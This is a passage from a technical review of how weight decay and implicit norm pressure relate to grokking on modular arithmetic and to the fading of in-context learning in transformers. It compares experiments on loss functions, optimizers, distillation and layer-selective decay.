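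Collapse could also account for the λ = 0 run of Nanda and colleagues, who used the same arithmetic task and cross-entropy, but confirming this would require the logits from that run. In new experiments, recording how often the correct answer's gradient is exactly zero takes very little extra computation. The software implementation can also matter. Prieto and colleagues found that rewriting a standard PyTorch function in a mathematically equivalent form let some networks learn for longer.

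### Learning from a teacher while the norm rises

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, make the strongest claim against norm-pressure explanations. They report grokking without weight decay while the weight norm rose continuously, and conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking. But in their experiments, a teacher network supplied additional training targets.

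The teacher was a one-layer transformer trained on 35% of the sums modulo 113 until it grokked. It was then used to train a student on sums modulo 107 by distillation, in which the student's loss measured its error against both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities. With 30% of the sums, the student generalized quickly under Adam without weight decay. It also generalized with 20% of the sums, although training without a teacher failed on that amount of data with or without weight decay, even after 30,000 steps.

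Only the comparison without a teacher bears on the removal test. When trained on 30% of the sums, the network grokked with AdamW at λ = 1 but did not grok within 15,000 steps with Adam and no weight decay. These runs used StableMax, so ordinary softmax collapse is unlikely to have caused the failure. The result need not contradict Prieto and colleagues, who used more of the data in their main experiment, but it shows that StableMax does not guarantee grokking at λ = 0 within a run of ordinary length.

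Distillation can replace decay in two ways. The teacher's probabilities carry information about modular arithmetic beyond the correct answers, so memorizing only the answers might fit the training targets less well than learning the rule. Matching probabilities that are not exactly 0 or 1 also discourages the student from enlarging its logits without limit. If the teacher needed decay to find the rule, decay still contributed indirectly. The experiment shows that a student can learn a general solution while its norm rises, but not that an ordinary memorizing solution would fade under the same conditions without the teacher.

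Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi also cite the fact that their student networks ended with larger norms than they started with as evidence against the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues. But that theory compares the weight norms of memorization and the rule at the same logits, and does not involve the norm of the initial weights.

### Penalties on other norms

An experiment without L2 decay can still penalize large weights in another way. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo and colleagues (2025) trained an attention-free network on 40% of the sums modulo 97. It grokked with an L1 penalty and with a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of a weight matrix's singular values), which favors low-rank matrices. In both cases, as with L2, grokking came sooner when the product of the learning rate and the penalty strength was larger.

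These runs show that the Euclidean norm is not special, but they still apply explicit pressure on weight size. They also suggest that L1's failure in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues depends on the network or the strength of the penalty. Prieto and colleagues suggest that L1 may fail to hold back large weights because it pulls equally hard on every nonzero weight, whereas rescaling enlarges large weights more than small ones.

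### Why the results conflict

The table sorts the main differences between the experiments and gives the most direct comparison for each.

| Difference | Pattern at λ = 0 | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Shallow networks can grok with squared error, while cross-entropy runs often stall | Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with StableMax in the same network, and it grokked |
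| Initialization or output scale | A larger scale lengthens the delay | Prieto and colleagues varied the output scale, which changed the delay only where networks generalized anyway |
| Optimizer | Adam can grok with slingshots, while gradient descent with momentum failed on the same task | Thilak and colleagues swapped the optimizer and varied ε, but both changes also affect the size of the steps |
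| Numerical precision | Lower precision stops progress earlier | Prieto and colleagues changed only the precision of the softmax calculation |
| Training length | Some runs need 100,000 steps or more, while others stop after 15,000 to 40,000 | Not isolated, since the long and short runs also differ in task, data or network |

Precision is the best-controlled of these differences. There is also good evidence that the loss matters, but its effect depends on depth. Prieto and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer generalized under squared error without weight decay, but deeper networks in the same settings did not. Squared error doesn't reward endlessly growing logits, so something else must stop the deeper networks from generalizing. None of the output scales that Prieto and colleagues tried led to grokking under cross-entropy without regularization. The lazy-to-rich account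 can therefore explain how long some networks take to generalize, but initialization alone does not explain why others never do.

Prieto and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that their networks made more progress at λ = 0 when trained on a larger share of the sums. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether decay is needed just because one used 30% of the table and the other 60%.

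### Could implicit norm pressure have done the work?

Defenders of the norm-pressure explanation can attribute all of these counterexamples to implicit pressure. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear. A rising norm does not rule out implicit pressure, because the bias toward large margins can operate while the norm grows.

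In a network with three layers and no bias terms, doubling the weights multiplies the logits by eight. Suppose such a network's norm rises from 50 to 100 as it moves from memorization to the rule, while its smallest margin rises from 5 to 80. The rule would need a norm of only about 40 to produce a margin of 5, so it is the more efficient solution despite its larger norm. If the margin had risen only to 20, the rule would need a norm of about 63 to produce a margin of 5. Memorization, which needs only 50, would then be more efficient, and implicit pressure on the Euclidean norm could not explain the switch.

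A rising norm refutes the claim that a network must shrink to a particular norm before it can generalize, at least for that network. It also counts against any account in which the norm has to fall first, including the first-passage law if applied at λ = 0. Testing the implicit version requires comparing the two solutions' norms at the same margin. Prieto and colleagues, like Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, report the raw norm, which cannot distinguish the two cases in the example.

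Holding the norm fixed does not remove implicit pressure either. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, with initial weights eight times the usual size and a constant norm. The network still grokked, so a falling norm cannot have been the cause. But at a constant norm, a network can lower its loss only by changing the direction of its weights, and directions that give larger margins have an advantage. ⊥Grad creates a similar situation under plain gradient descent, because its steps are at right angles to the weights and so cannot shorten them.

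Squared error offers a better test because the outputs have fixed targets, so growing the weights can't keep lowering the loss. Gromov found that the weight norms began to rise at the onset of grokking. The training loss was still falling then, so part of the growth may only have brought the outputs closer to their targets. The rise would be strong evidence that the rule needed a larger norm than memorization if the outputs had already reached those targets.

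The pressure may also act on a norm other than the Euclidean one. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) imitates the implicit bias of Adam with a tiny penalty on the largest absolute weight. Under such pressure, a network could move from the weights (1.9, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1). This move lowers the largest weight from 1.9 to 1 but raises the Euclidean norm from 1.9 to 2, so a rising Euclidean norm is not evidence against this version of the norm-pressure explanation. But anyone who defends it has to name the norm in advance, because afterward one can often find some measure of size that fell.

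The StableMax runs are harder to reconcile with the defense. Lyu and Li's theorem about margins covers losses that fall exponentially as the logits grow, but the StableMax loss falls much more slowly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect those networks to drift toward large margins, and a defender would have to show by other means that they did.

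## Transient in-context learning with and without L2 regularization

Removing weight decay gives a clearer result for in-context learning (ICL) than for grokking, where experimental results conflict on whether memorization survives at λ = 0. ICL fades without any decay or penalty, and a moderate L2 penalty prevents this. If in-weights learning (IWL) replaced ICL because stored labels need a smaller norm, ICL should have persisted without the penalty and faded with it.

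### How ICL fades at λ = 0

The main evidence comes from the 2023 experiment by Singh and colleagues, who trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, with 20 images of each. Each training sequence had eight labeled images followed by an unlabeled one, the query. Three of the labeled images showed the same character as the query and three showed one other character, so the network could not find the answer by picking the most frequent label.

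The ICL test used random labels of 0 and 1, so guessing gave 50% accuracy. In the IWL test, the characters kept their usual labels, but none of the eight images showed the query's character, so the network had to recall the label. A guess would be right one time in 1,600.

Singh and colleagues trained their models with Adam and cross-entropy for up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, with two seeds per setting. About 10²⁷ different sequences are possible, so hardly any sequence occurred twice. But each image was the query about 50,000 times over a full run, so the model had plenty of opportunity to store its label.

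Without an L2 penalty, accuracy on the IWL test slowly rose as ICL faded. The fading was visible only because the runs were so long. Stephanie Chan and others had trained with the same settings in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL peaked. In a removal test of that length, ICL would have appeared to persist at λ = 0.

Other settings changed how fast ICL faded but did not stop it. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Increasing the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 made ICL peak higher and decline more slowly. Using more images per character also raised the peak but made the decline faster. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models. ICL did not emerge with every seed on this data, but whenever it did, it later faded.

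### What the L2 penalty changed

Singh and colleagues then added L2 penalties of different strengths. As the strength increased, ICL accuracy declined less, until it stayed flat for the rest of the run. At that strength, accuracy on the IWL test rose slightly and then fell. Above a strength of about 0.0001, ICL faded again, and accuracy on the IWL test never rose above zero.

ICL faded in this network even without an L2 penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused the fading in that run. This result alone refutes the explicit version of the norm-pressure explanation for this network. In the runs with a moderate penalty, explicit norm pressure had the opposite effect and helped preserve ICL.

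The norm-pressure explanation fits the fading of in-weights learning (IWL) better than the fading of in-context learning. Under a moderate L2 penalty, IWL accuracy rises and then falls, while without the penalty it keeps rising, as the explanation predicts. However, the accuracies are so low that Singh and colleagues had to enlarge the scale of the plot to show this pattern.

The second fading of ICL, under a strong penalty, does not support the norm-pressure explanation, which requires a successor that fits the data with a smaller norm. No such successor appeared. Singh and colleagues call these networks over-regularized, and a penalty strong enough to stop a network from fitting its data can destroy any solution. However, the IWL test cannot determine what replaced ICL, because it does not detect the hybrid strategy that did so in the group's smaller network. That strategy also needs the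 correct label to appear in the context.

Without weight decay, implicit norm pressure could still favor stored labels, even where a moderate penalty favors ICL. Under cross-entropy, the implicit bias toward large margins depends on the training example with the smallest margin. If ICL handles some sequences badly because the query looks unlike the other images of its character, it might need a larger norm than stored labels to reach a given margin on every sequence. The underlying cause would then be those sequences, which raise the training loss under ICL regardless of norm pressure.

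### Whether ICL has the smaller norm

Singh and colleagues conclude that the ICL circuit has a lower norm than the IWL circuit. They infer this from which strategy survived at each penalty strength in the sweep, and did not measure the norm of either circuit.

The inference is reasonable if training finds the solution with the lowest penalized loss. Suppose storing labels fits the data slightly better than ICL but needs a larger norm. Storing labels would then have the lower penalized loss at λ = 0, and ICL would have it once λ is large enough for ICL's smaller norm to outweigh its worse fit. This agrees with the sweep up to λ = 0.0001, and with Varma and colleagues' view that ICL is the more efficient method here.

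Adam makes the inference less certain. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003 after 4,000 steps and then fell with the inverse square root of the step number, to about 1% of its peak by the end. With this schedule and plain gradient descent, a penalty of strength 0.0001 acting alone would reduce the norm by at most about 5% over all 50 million steps. The penalty probably had a visible effect only because Adam amplifies it for weights with small loss gradients.

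Weights that serve a single character may be in this position, since each character is the query in only about 2% of the batches. The penalty could therefore hinder stored labels more than ICL even if both needed the same norm. This distortion would disappear if training fully converged, because the loss gradient and the penalty would then cancel for every weight, whatever Adam divides them by. But the weights may still be changing even if the ICL curve stays flat for a whole run.

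The norm each strategy needs would not be difficult to measure directly. Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that only ICL can solve and others on data that only IWL can solve, to test whether a wider network helps each strategy. Comparing the norms of two such networks at the same logits, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition, would show which strategy needs the smaller norm. The total norm may still not show which parts of the network account for the difference, which is why Singh and colleagues also tried decay on selected layers, and Nguyen and Reddy (2024) modeled a penalty on the ICL mechanism alone.

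If the inference is wrong, the removal test still stands, because it does not depend on which circuit has the smaller norm.

### Transient ridge regression without decay

A similar change happens at λ = 0 in the regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues. Each training sequence contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The eight weights, written t, are the same throughout a sequence and are called its task. The network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Carroll and colleagues drew the tasks from a fixed set of size M, with M between 1 and 32,768, and also trained a network on an unlimited supply of tasks.

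One solution is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

t = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

where X and Y hold the earlier pairs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. It works for tasks that the network has never seen. The σ² term is itself an L2 penalty, but on the estimate that the network computes within a sequence, so it has nothing to do with decay of the network's own weights. The other solution is to memorize the M training tasks and average them, giving the most weight to those that best fit the earlier pairs. This is the best possible predictor for the training data when M is finite, but it does badly on new tasks.

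The runs used Adam with weight decay set to zero and lasted 150,000 steps. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose toward that of the memorizing solution. It was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and about 14,700 steps with 128. With 362 or more tasks, the network stayed close to ridge regression until the end.

These transformers were also trained with squared error, which doesn't create the usual form of implicit margin pressure. The results are therefore better evidence than the handwritten-character experiments that a general solution can fade without norm pressure. But there were no matching runs with weight decay, so they don't show whether decay would preserve ridge regression the way L2 preserved ICL.

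### ICL on unseen tokens

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) report in *Dual Process Learning* that L2 regularization does not preserve every kind of ICL. They distinguish two kinds based on embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens (words or parts of words). Conditional ICL means solving a task from the context when all the embeddings are intact. Structural ICL means still solving it when one or more tokens are unfamiliar because their embeddings have been replaced with random numbers.

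For example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word. A network with structural ICL can do the same from the sentence pattern. A network with only conditional ICL also uses the context, but it relies on information in the embeddings that new tokens lack. Singh and colleagues tested familiar characters with new labels, so their result concerns conditional ICL.

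Anand and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and found that structural ICL appeared early in training and then fell to chance. They reproduced this in a six-layer network trained to sort 10,000 artificial tokens into nouns and adjectives. In this network, structural ICL disappeared under every token distribution they tried, while some conditional ICL usually remained. Structural ICL disappeared at about the time a simple classifier could first read a token's part of speech from its embedding, which suggests the network had started to rely on stored information.

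Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference on data in which a few tokens were very common and most were rare, and the network still failed on rare and random tokens. Resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps did preserve structural ICL, because the network could never rely on their content for long. Resetting them only during an early part of training was enough to preserve it, and also let the network store information about common tokens.

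Anand and colleagues present the increase in decay as a test of the remedy that Singh and colleagues proposed, but the two methods differ. Singh and colleagues added an L2 penalty to the loss and trained with Adam, while the six-layer network used AdamW. If its learning rate stayed at 0.00005, decay of 0.1 alone would shrink the weights by about 26% over 60,000 steps, and decay of 0.01 by about 3%, so the pressure was modest even at the higher setting. Raising AdamW's decay did not preserve structural ICL, but the experiment did not test an L2 penalty under Adam. Because neither setting was zero, it also does not show whether decay contributed to the disappearance of structural ICL.

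### Other causes of the fading

None of the four other proposed explanations for why ICL fades requires weight decay. They overlap, since three assume that the later solution achieves a lower training loss and the fourth works best if it does.

The simplest explanation is that stored labels eventually fit the training data better. To use ICL, the network must recognize which earlier images show the same character as the query, although the handwriting differs. Attention, the part of a transformer that does this matching, always gives some weight to the wrong positions. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this imperfect match leaves a small cross-entropy loss even when every answer is correct. Training keeps reducing that loss, which slowly moves the network toward using labels stored in its weights. Later layers can amplify a mostly correct match, so ICL's disadvantage probably comes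 mainly from sequences in which the images look very different.

The 2025 study by Singh and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the images of the query's character in each sequence with exact copies of the query. ICL then emerged and persisted in a two-layer transformer, and it showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network. The comparison in the larger network is weaker because its ordinary run had not fully lost ICL by the end. An exact match might also reduce the norm that ICL needs, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effects of lower loss and lower norm. Combined with the L2 sweep, however, it favors lower loss. The two-layer runs were presumably at λ = 0, since their description lists Adam's settings but no decay or penalty.

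The second account comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*. They analyze a model with two separate predictors, one that stores an answer for each input and one that averages the labels in the context, weighted by how similar each example is to the query. A gate chooses between them for each input. The stored answer improves every time the input comes up. With C possible labels, its extra loss after N appearances is at most roughly

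((C − 1)/2) · log(N)/N

The context predictor cannot improve in the same way, because the wrong labels in the context always receive some weight. If k of the L labels are wrong, and leaving out a small constant, its loss is at least

k / (k + (L − k)e^(2√B))

where B limits how sharply the predictor can distinguish similar from dissimilar examples. Take five wrong labels out of eight, as in the handwriting task, with B = 1. The loss then cannot fall below about 0.18. With ten possible labels, the stored answer should do better than that after roughly 120 appearances. Sharper matching postpones this, since B = 9 lowers the limit to 0.004, but it requires larger matching weights. In this model, a penalty on those weights would therefore harm ICL, and it could preserve ICL only by harming the stored answers more.

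A real network has no advance information about which predictor will do better, so Chan and colleagues use regret, which is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the average regret of the methods that update the gate and the stored answers shrinks toward zero, the whole model's average loss approaches that of the best stored predictor or a lower value. The gate comes to favor the predictor with the lower accumulated loss on each input, so it can still favor ICL on rare inputs after switching away from it on common ones.

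Their experiments with two-layer transformers mostly agree with this. ICL weakened as the dataset grew, and it faded earlier for common classes than for rare ones. When they added enough noise to the inputs to make storage unreliable, ICL persisted at every dataset size. But a tenth of the sequences had no useful example in the context, which gave stored labels an advantage. In the 2023 experiment by Singh and colleagues, the context always contained the answer. Chan and colleagues do not resolve that case, and they found examples in which ICL persisted when both strategies could do equally well.

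Carroll and colleagues offer a third account, in which the balance between loss and complexity shifts during training. It borrows a result from Bayesian statistics, where the preference for a solution depends on how well it fits n samples and on how complex it is. The solution with the smaller value of

nL + c·log n

is preferred, where L is its loss and c is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that works like an effective number of parameters. Suppose ridge regression has a loss that is 0.01 higher than that of the memorizing solution, but a coefficient that is 20 lower. At n = 1,000, the worse fit costs 10 and the simplicity saves about 138, so ridge regression is preferred. At n = 100,000, the cost is 1,000 and the saving only about 230. The preference changes at about n = 20,000.

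Carroll and colleagues estimate the coefficient from how much the loss rises on average when they move the weights slightly, not from the weight norm, so a network with large weights can have a low coefficient if its loss is insensitive to most changes. For networks that had memorized their tasks, the estimate grew with M and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where ridge regression became transient, as the account predicts. The estimate unexpectedly leveled off above M = 32. The theory also implies that ridge regression should eventually disappear in every network trained on a finite number of tasks, but it never did in those trained on 362 or more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that training by gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference only loosely.

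The last account attributes the transience of ICL to competition inside the network. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer that sees two labeled images and a query, with 12,800 characters in all. In this network, ICL is replaced by a hybrid strategy they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). At the end of training, they tested the network with the correct label in the context but attached to the wrong image, and it chose that label over the other one about 99% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network produced it only 0.08% of the time. The strategy that replaced ICL therefore did not rely only on information stored in the weights.

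Both strategies use the second layer to copy a label to the output, but they use the first layer differently. For ICL, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label after it. For CIWL, each label position attends mainly to itself, so the second layer can recognize the query's label. When Singh and colleagues combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier checkpoints, the network still used ICL at the checkpoints where it had originally done so, so the switch took place almost entirely in the first layer.

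Sharing also helps explain why ICL appears at all. On data that only ICL can solve, the network was stuck for a long time when trained from scratch, but it learned quickly when given a second layer that had already learned CIWL. The slow development of CIWL, the later solution, therefore helped ICL to form. But once CIWL was complete, ICL no longer emerged, even on data that allowed both.

Singh and colleagues summarize these interactions in a small model that learns four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, by minimizing

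(E_ICL + μ) · E_CIWL + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Here E_ICL is the error of a mechanism built from a, b and c, and E_CIWL is the error of one built from d, b and c. The constant μ ≥ 0 gives CIWL an advantage when it is positive, because perfect ICL still leaves a loss of μ·E_CIWL, while perfect CIWL reduces the first term to zero. In the simulations, a has 20 entries and d has 160, so ICL is faster to learn. With μ = 0.1, ICL forms first and then disappears as d develops. With μ = 0, ICL stays and d shrinks to zero.

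The last term resembles norm pressure because, once d has grown, α‖d‖² acts like an L2 penalty on a and pushes the unused mechanism toward zero. But the term represents competition for the first layer, and it penalizes whichever mechanism is losing. Which one loses depends on μ, the difference in loss, and on the speed of learning. A mechanism's norm can therefore shrink as the mechanism fades without being the reason it lost.

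## Applying weight decay to only part of the network

A single λ puts pressure on every weight at once, so a run shows only the combined effect on both solutions. A global penalty may preserve ICL because it weakens stored labels even more than it weakens ICL. It may also fall mainly on the weights that ICL needs, in which case ICL fades even if stored labels take up more norm overall. Giving each part of the network its own strength can separate these cases. The penalty then becomes

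(λ_A/2)‖θ_A‖² + (λ_M/2)‖θ_M‖²

where θ_A contains the weights of the attention layers and θ_M those of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks in a transformer that process each position separately. Two groups have tried this on transient ICL. Both saw ICL fade with decay on attention alone, but they disagree about what happens without any decay.

### Selective decay in a 12-layer network

Singh and colleagues (2023) applied weight decay to only one of three parts of their network: the attention layers, the MLP layers, or the image network that turns each handwritten character into a list of numbers. ICL still faded when the decay was on the attention layers, but it faded less when the decay was on the MLP layers or the image network.

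Singh and colleagues connect this to earlier research that located stored information in MLP layers. If the network stores the labels there, weight decay on the MLPs makes them harder to store, and ICL survives because it faces weaker competition. They take this as further evidence that ICL normally fades because it competes with stored labels.

ICL fades in this network even without weight decay, so its fading when decay is applied only to attention does not by itself show that the decay contributed. Showing a contribution would require ICL to fade sooner than in a run without decay.

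The explanation also fits the image network poorly, because that network comes before the transformer's MLP layers and both strategies depend on it. Weight decay there might make individual images harder to memorize, or it might make the network represent images of the same character more similarly, which would help ICL directly. The image network also appears to use batch normalization, since Singh and colleagues exempt batch-normalization parameters from their L2 penalty. Decay on weights that feed into such a layer mainly affects their learning speed, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to the norm each strategy needs.

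Networks can also store labels without MLPs. The two-layer network in the 2025 study by Singh and colleagues had only attention layers, yet the hybrid strategy that recalls labels from the weights still replaced ICL. Eight attention heads in the second layer handled 12,800 labels, probably by storing many of them in overlapping form. In such a network, decay on attention would put pressure on both ICL and the strategy that replaces it.

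### A model with separate parts for ICL and memorization

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) built a model in which decay on one component makes ICL fade. Their dataset contains K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. A training sequence has 100 labeled items followed by an unlabeled target, an exact copy of one of them. The network can copy that item's label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. The ICL test uses new items, and the IWL test uses a familiar target with no copy in the sequence.

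The first experiment used a transformer with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.01. The background weight decay was 10⁻¹⁰, so weak that decay alone would take about 700 billion steps to halve the weights. In-context learning faded in long runs if weight decay was much stronger on the attention layer than on the MLP.

To explain this, they assumed that the attention head handles ICL, the MLP handles memorization, and the two simply add their logits. They also reduced the head to two adjustable numbers, β and w. The score in favor of the label +1 is then

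z = z_MLP + w · Σ aⱼℓⱼ

where z_MLP is the MLP's logit for the target, ℓⱼ is the label of item j in the sequence, and aⱼ is the share of attention that item j receives. The number β sets how sharply attention singles out items similar to the target. With 100 nearly unrelated items, β = 10 gives the exact copy more than 99% of the attention. The number w sets how strongly the label found this way affects the answer.

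Which solution comes first depends on the size of the dataset. The MLP takes longer to memorize when there are more items (K), but the time the head needs to learn ICL does not depend on K. In the transformer, the order changed at about 10,000 items. The MLP memorized the labels before ICL could form when there were far fewer items, but when there were far more, ICL formed first and the MLP continued to memorize slowly.

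### How decay on the head makes ICL fade

Once ICL has formed, the head adds about w to the logit of the correct label. Let φ be the amount that the MLP adds. The cross-entropy loss for one item is log(1 + e^(−(φ + w))), which is close to e^(−(φ + w)) when it is small. Averaging over the dataset and adding a penalty of strength λ_w on w alone gives

loss ≈ c₃e^(−w) + λ_w w²/2

where c₃ is the average of e^(−φ) over the items. At the start of training φ is near zero and c₃ is near 1. As the MLP memorizes the labels, φ rises and c₃ falls.

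Under gradient descent, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λ_w w

The first term is the push from the training loss to make w larger, and the second is the pull of decay. They balance when c₃e^(−w) = λ_w w, or

w·e^w = c₃/λ_w

The balance is at w = W(c₃/λ_w), where W is the Lambert W function, which can't be written as a combination of ordinary functions. For positive y, W(y) is the number x for which x·e^x = y. Because W(y) increases with y, w falls as memorization lowers c₃. The table shows this for λ_w = 0.001.

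| c₃ | c₃/λ_w | w at the balance | Probability of the correct label from the head alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 63.8% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50.2% |

Decay is equally strong in every row, but the push that opposes it changes because a network that can already produce the answer gains little from a strong head. ICL fades at about the point where c₃ falls to λ_w. In separate tests of the MLP, Nguyen and Reddy found that c₃ could fall below 0.00001, so it could get as low as λ_w.

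Since c₃ is an average of e^(−φ), a few unlearned items can keep it high. If the MLP still gives 1% of the items a logit of zero, c₃ is at least 0.01 and w is at least 1.75. So in this model, ICL loses its strength only when the MLP has memorized nearly the whole dataset.

With λ_w = 0, dw/dt = c₃e^(−w), which is always positive, so the strength w keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that ICL persists without decay on the head and that any positive λ_w can make it fade if memorization goes far enough. With λ_w at the background strength of 10⁻¹⁰, memorization would have to go extremely far. Even with c₃ at 0.00001, growth and decay would balance at w ≈ 9.3, where the head is still very strong.

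This argument covers only w, but accuracy on new items also depends on the MLP, which gives each new item a logit whose sign is unrelated to the correct label. If that logit were larger than w in magnitude, accuracy would drop to chance even though w had never fallen. Once ICL has formed, the factor e^(−w) slows memorization about 190-fold at w = 5.25, so the MLP's logit may not exceed w within any practical run, although the derivation does not rule this out.

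### Tests of the model

Nguyen and Reddy varied the strength of weight decay on the attention layer of the full transformer. They counted ICL as faded when accuracy had reached 99% and then dropped to 90%. Stronger decay made ICL fade sooner. In some runs, ICL formed but did not fade in the time available, and in others it never formed.

The equations suggest that stronger decay speeds up the fading by lowering the balance point for w. A smaller w leaves more loss for the MLP to reduce, so the MLP memorizes faster. At c₃ = 0.1, for example, raising λ_w from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the balance point from 3.39 to 1.75, which makes the MLP's gradient about five times as large.

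They also checked six predictions of the model in the full transformer, and all six held. The threshold dataset size grew as a power of the sequence length, with a predicted exponent of 1.43 and a measured one of 1.41. The median time to learn ICL grew in proportion to the sequence length, with a long tail of slow runs. Near the threshold, most of about 250 runs with different seeds either learned ICL early or never learned it. ICL also formed less often when every sequence contained equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels.

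These predictions mainly concern how ICL forms. The remaining one covers the fading and links the losses on the two tests. While w is large, the ICL loss is about e^(−w). On the IWL test there is no copy to find, so the head puts its weight on an essentially random label. That label is wrong half the time, at a cost of about w, which makes the average IWL loss about w/2. The model therefore predicts

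L_IWL ≈ −½ log L_ICL

and the same relation with the two losses exchanged after ICL has faded. The transformer's losses closely followed both curves. This supports the assumption that the two parts contribute separately in this network, but the relation does not depend on what makes w fall, so it is not evidence that decay is necessary.

### Comparing the two results

The table compares the outcomes in the 12-layer network with those in the one-layer transformer and the model derived from it.

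| Decay on | 12-layer network of Singh and colleagues | One-layer network and model of Nguyen and Reddy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ICL fades | The model predicts that ICL persists |
| Attention only | ICL fades | ICL fades |
| MLPs only | Less fading | The model predicts that ICL persists |
| Image network only | Less fading | No such component |
| All weights equally | ICL persists at moderate strength | Depends on the norm that each part needs |

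The agreement in the second row could be a coincidence, because ICL in the 12-layer network fades even without weight decay. The first row shows a real conflict. Nguyen and Reddy call the results of Singh and colleagues puzzling, and suggest that a global penalty's effects on different circuits are hard to disentangle in larger networks. That may explain the complicated response to a global penalty, but it cannot explain the run at λ = 0, which had no penalty.

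The most likely reason for the conflict is a difference in the data. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the target is an exact copy of an item in the sequence, whereas the 12-layer network had to match different drawings of the same character. When Singh and colleagues used exact copies in their 2025 study, ICL persisted in their networks too. The two lines of research therefore agree that ICL persists without weight decay when the match is exact. Neither paper reports the reverse experiment, adding noise to the copies in Nguyen and Reddy's task and checking whether ICL then fades at λ = 0.

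Nguyen and Reddy's model also leaves out most of the harm that imperfect attention can do. Attention to wrong labels makes the head's logit smaller, but a larger w can compensate as long as the correct label still dominates. ICL can therefore keep lowering its loss indefinitely, and memorization has no lasting advantage in fit. In the analysis by Chan and colleagues, by contrast, wrong labels in the context stop ICL's loss from falling below a certain level.

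The optimizer is another possible explanation. With SGD, the factor e^(−w) slows the MLP as soon as ICL solves the task. Adam's rescaling of the gradients would cancel much of this slowdown and give stored labels a better chance of catching up. Singh and colleagues used Adam, but neither paper changes only the optimizer, so this explanation remains untested.

Depth alone is a less likely cause. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads, the two-layer mechanism usually associated with ICL, and attributes the transience to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. Depths are hard to compare directly because the two tasks present labels differently. Nguyen and Reddy join each item and its label into a single input, so one attention layer can find the item and read its label. Singh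 and colleagues place the item and label at separate positions, and a one-layer network in their 2025 study learned the hybrid strategy but never ICL. No experiment isolates the effect of depth at λ = 0.

The two strategies may also compete for space in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly in networks with a wider stream. When they trained on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width helped IWL but did not consistently help ICL. They infer that a wider stream reduces competition. This is reasonable, because if the extra width had only helped IWL, ICL should have faded faster. Nguyen and Reddy's model does not include this competition for space.

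Adding the logits independently also rules out the kind of switch seen in the 2025 study, where the first layer stopped supporting ICL and began supporting the hybrid strategy. In that study's small model, only the competition term drives the ICL component toward zero, just as only decay lowers w in the additive model. Competition for shared weights can therefore cause the decline that Nguyen and Reddy attribute to decay. The width and first-layer experiments make this plausible, but they do not show that sharing explains the difference between the two papers.

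### Circuits that use both attention and MLPs

Applying weight decay to only some layers is informative only if those layers belong mainly to one solution. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits in a two-layer transformer and found that the solutions overlapped. They trained it on random sequences from K Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. The general solution looks up which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorizing solution recognizes which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalls its transition probabilities.

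Both solutions used the first attention layer to look up the previous state. Memorization needed both attention layers and both MLPs. The general solution also passed much of its information through the first MLP, although its method could work without an MLP. Decay on either type of layer would therefore penalize weights that both solutions used. If one solution then faded, the experimenter could not tell from the type of layer alone which solution the penalty had harmed more.

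With fewer than about 94 chains, this network never reached the general solution. With more, it reached the general solution but later switched to memorization. The time before the switch grew so steeply with the number of chains that Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which the general solution should last. They explain the switch by the training loss, since recognizing a familiar chain takes fewer observations than estimating its probabilities from scratch, and memorization therefore predicts better early in each sequence. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Neither explanation involves the weight norm.

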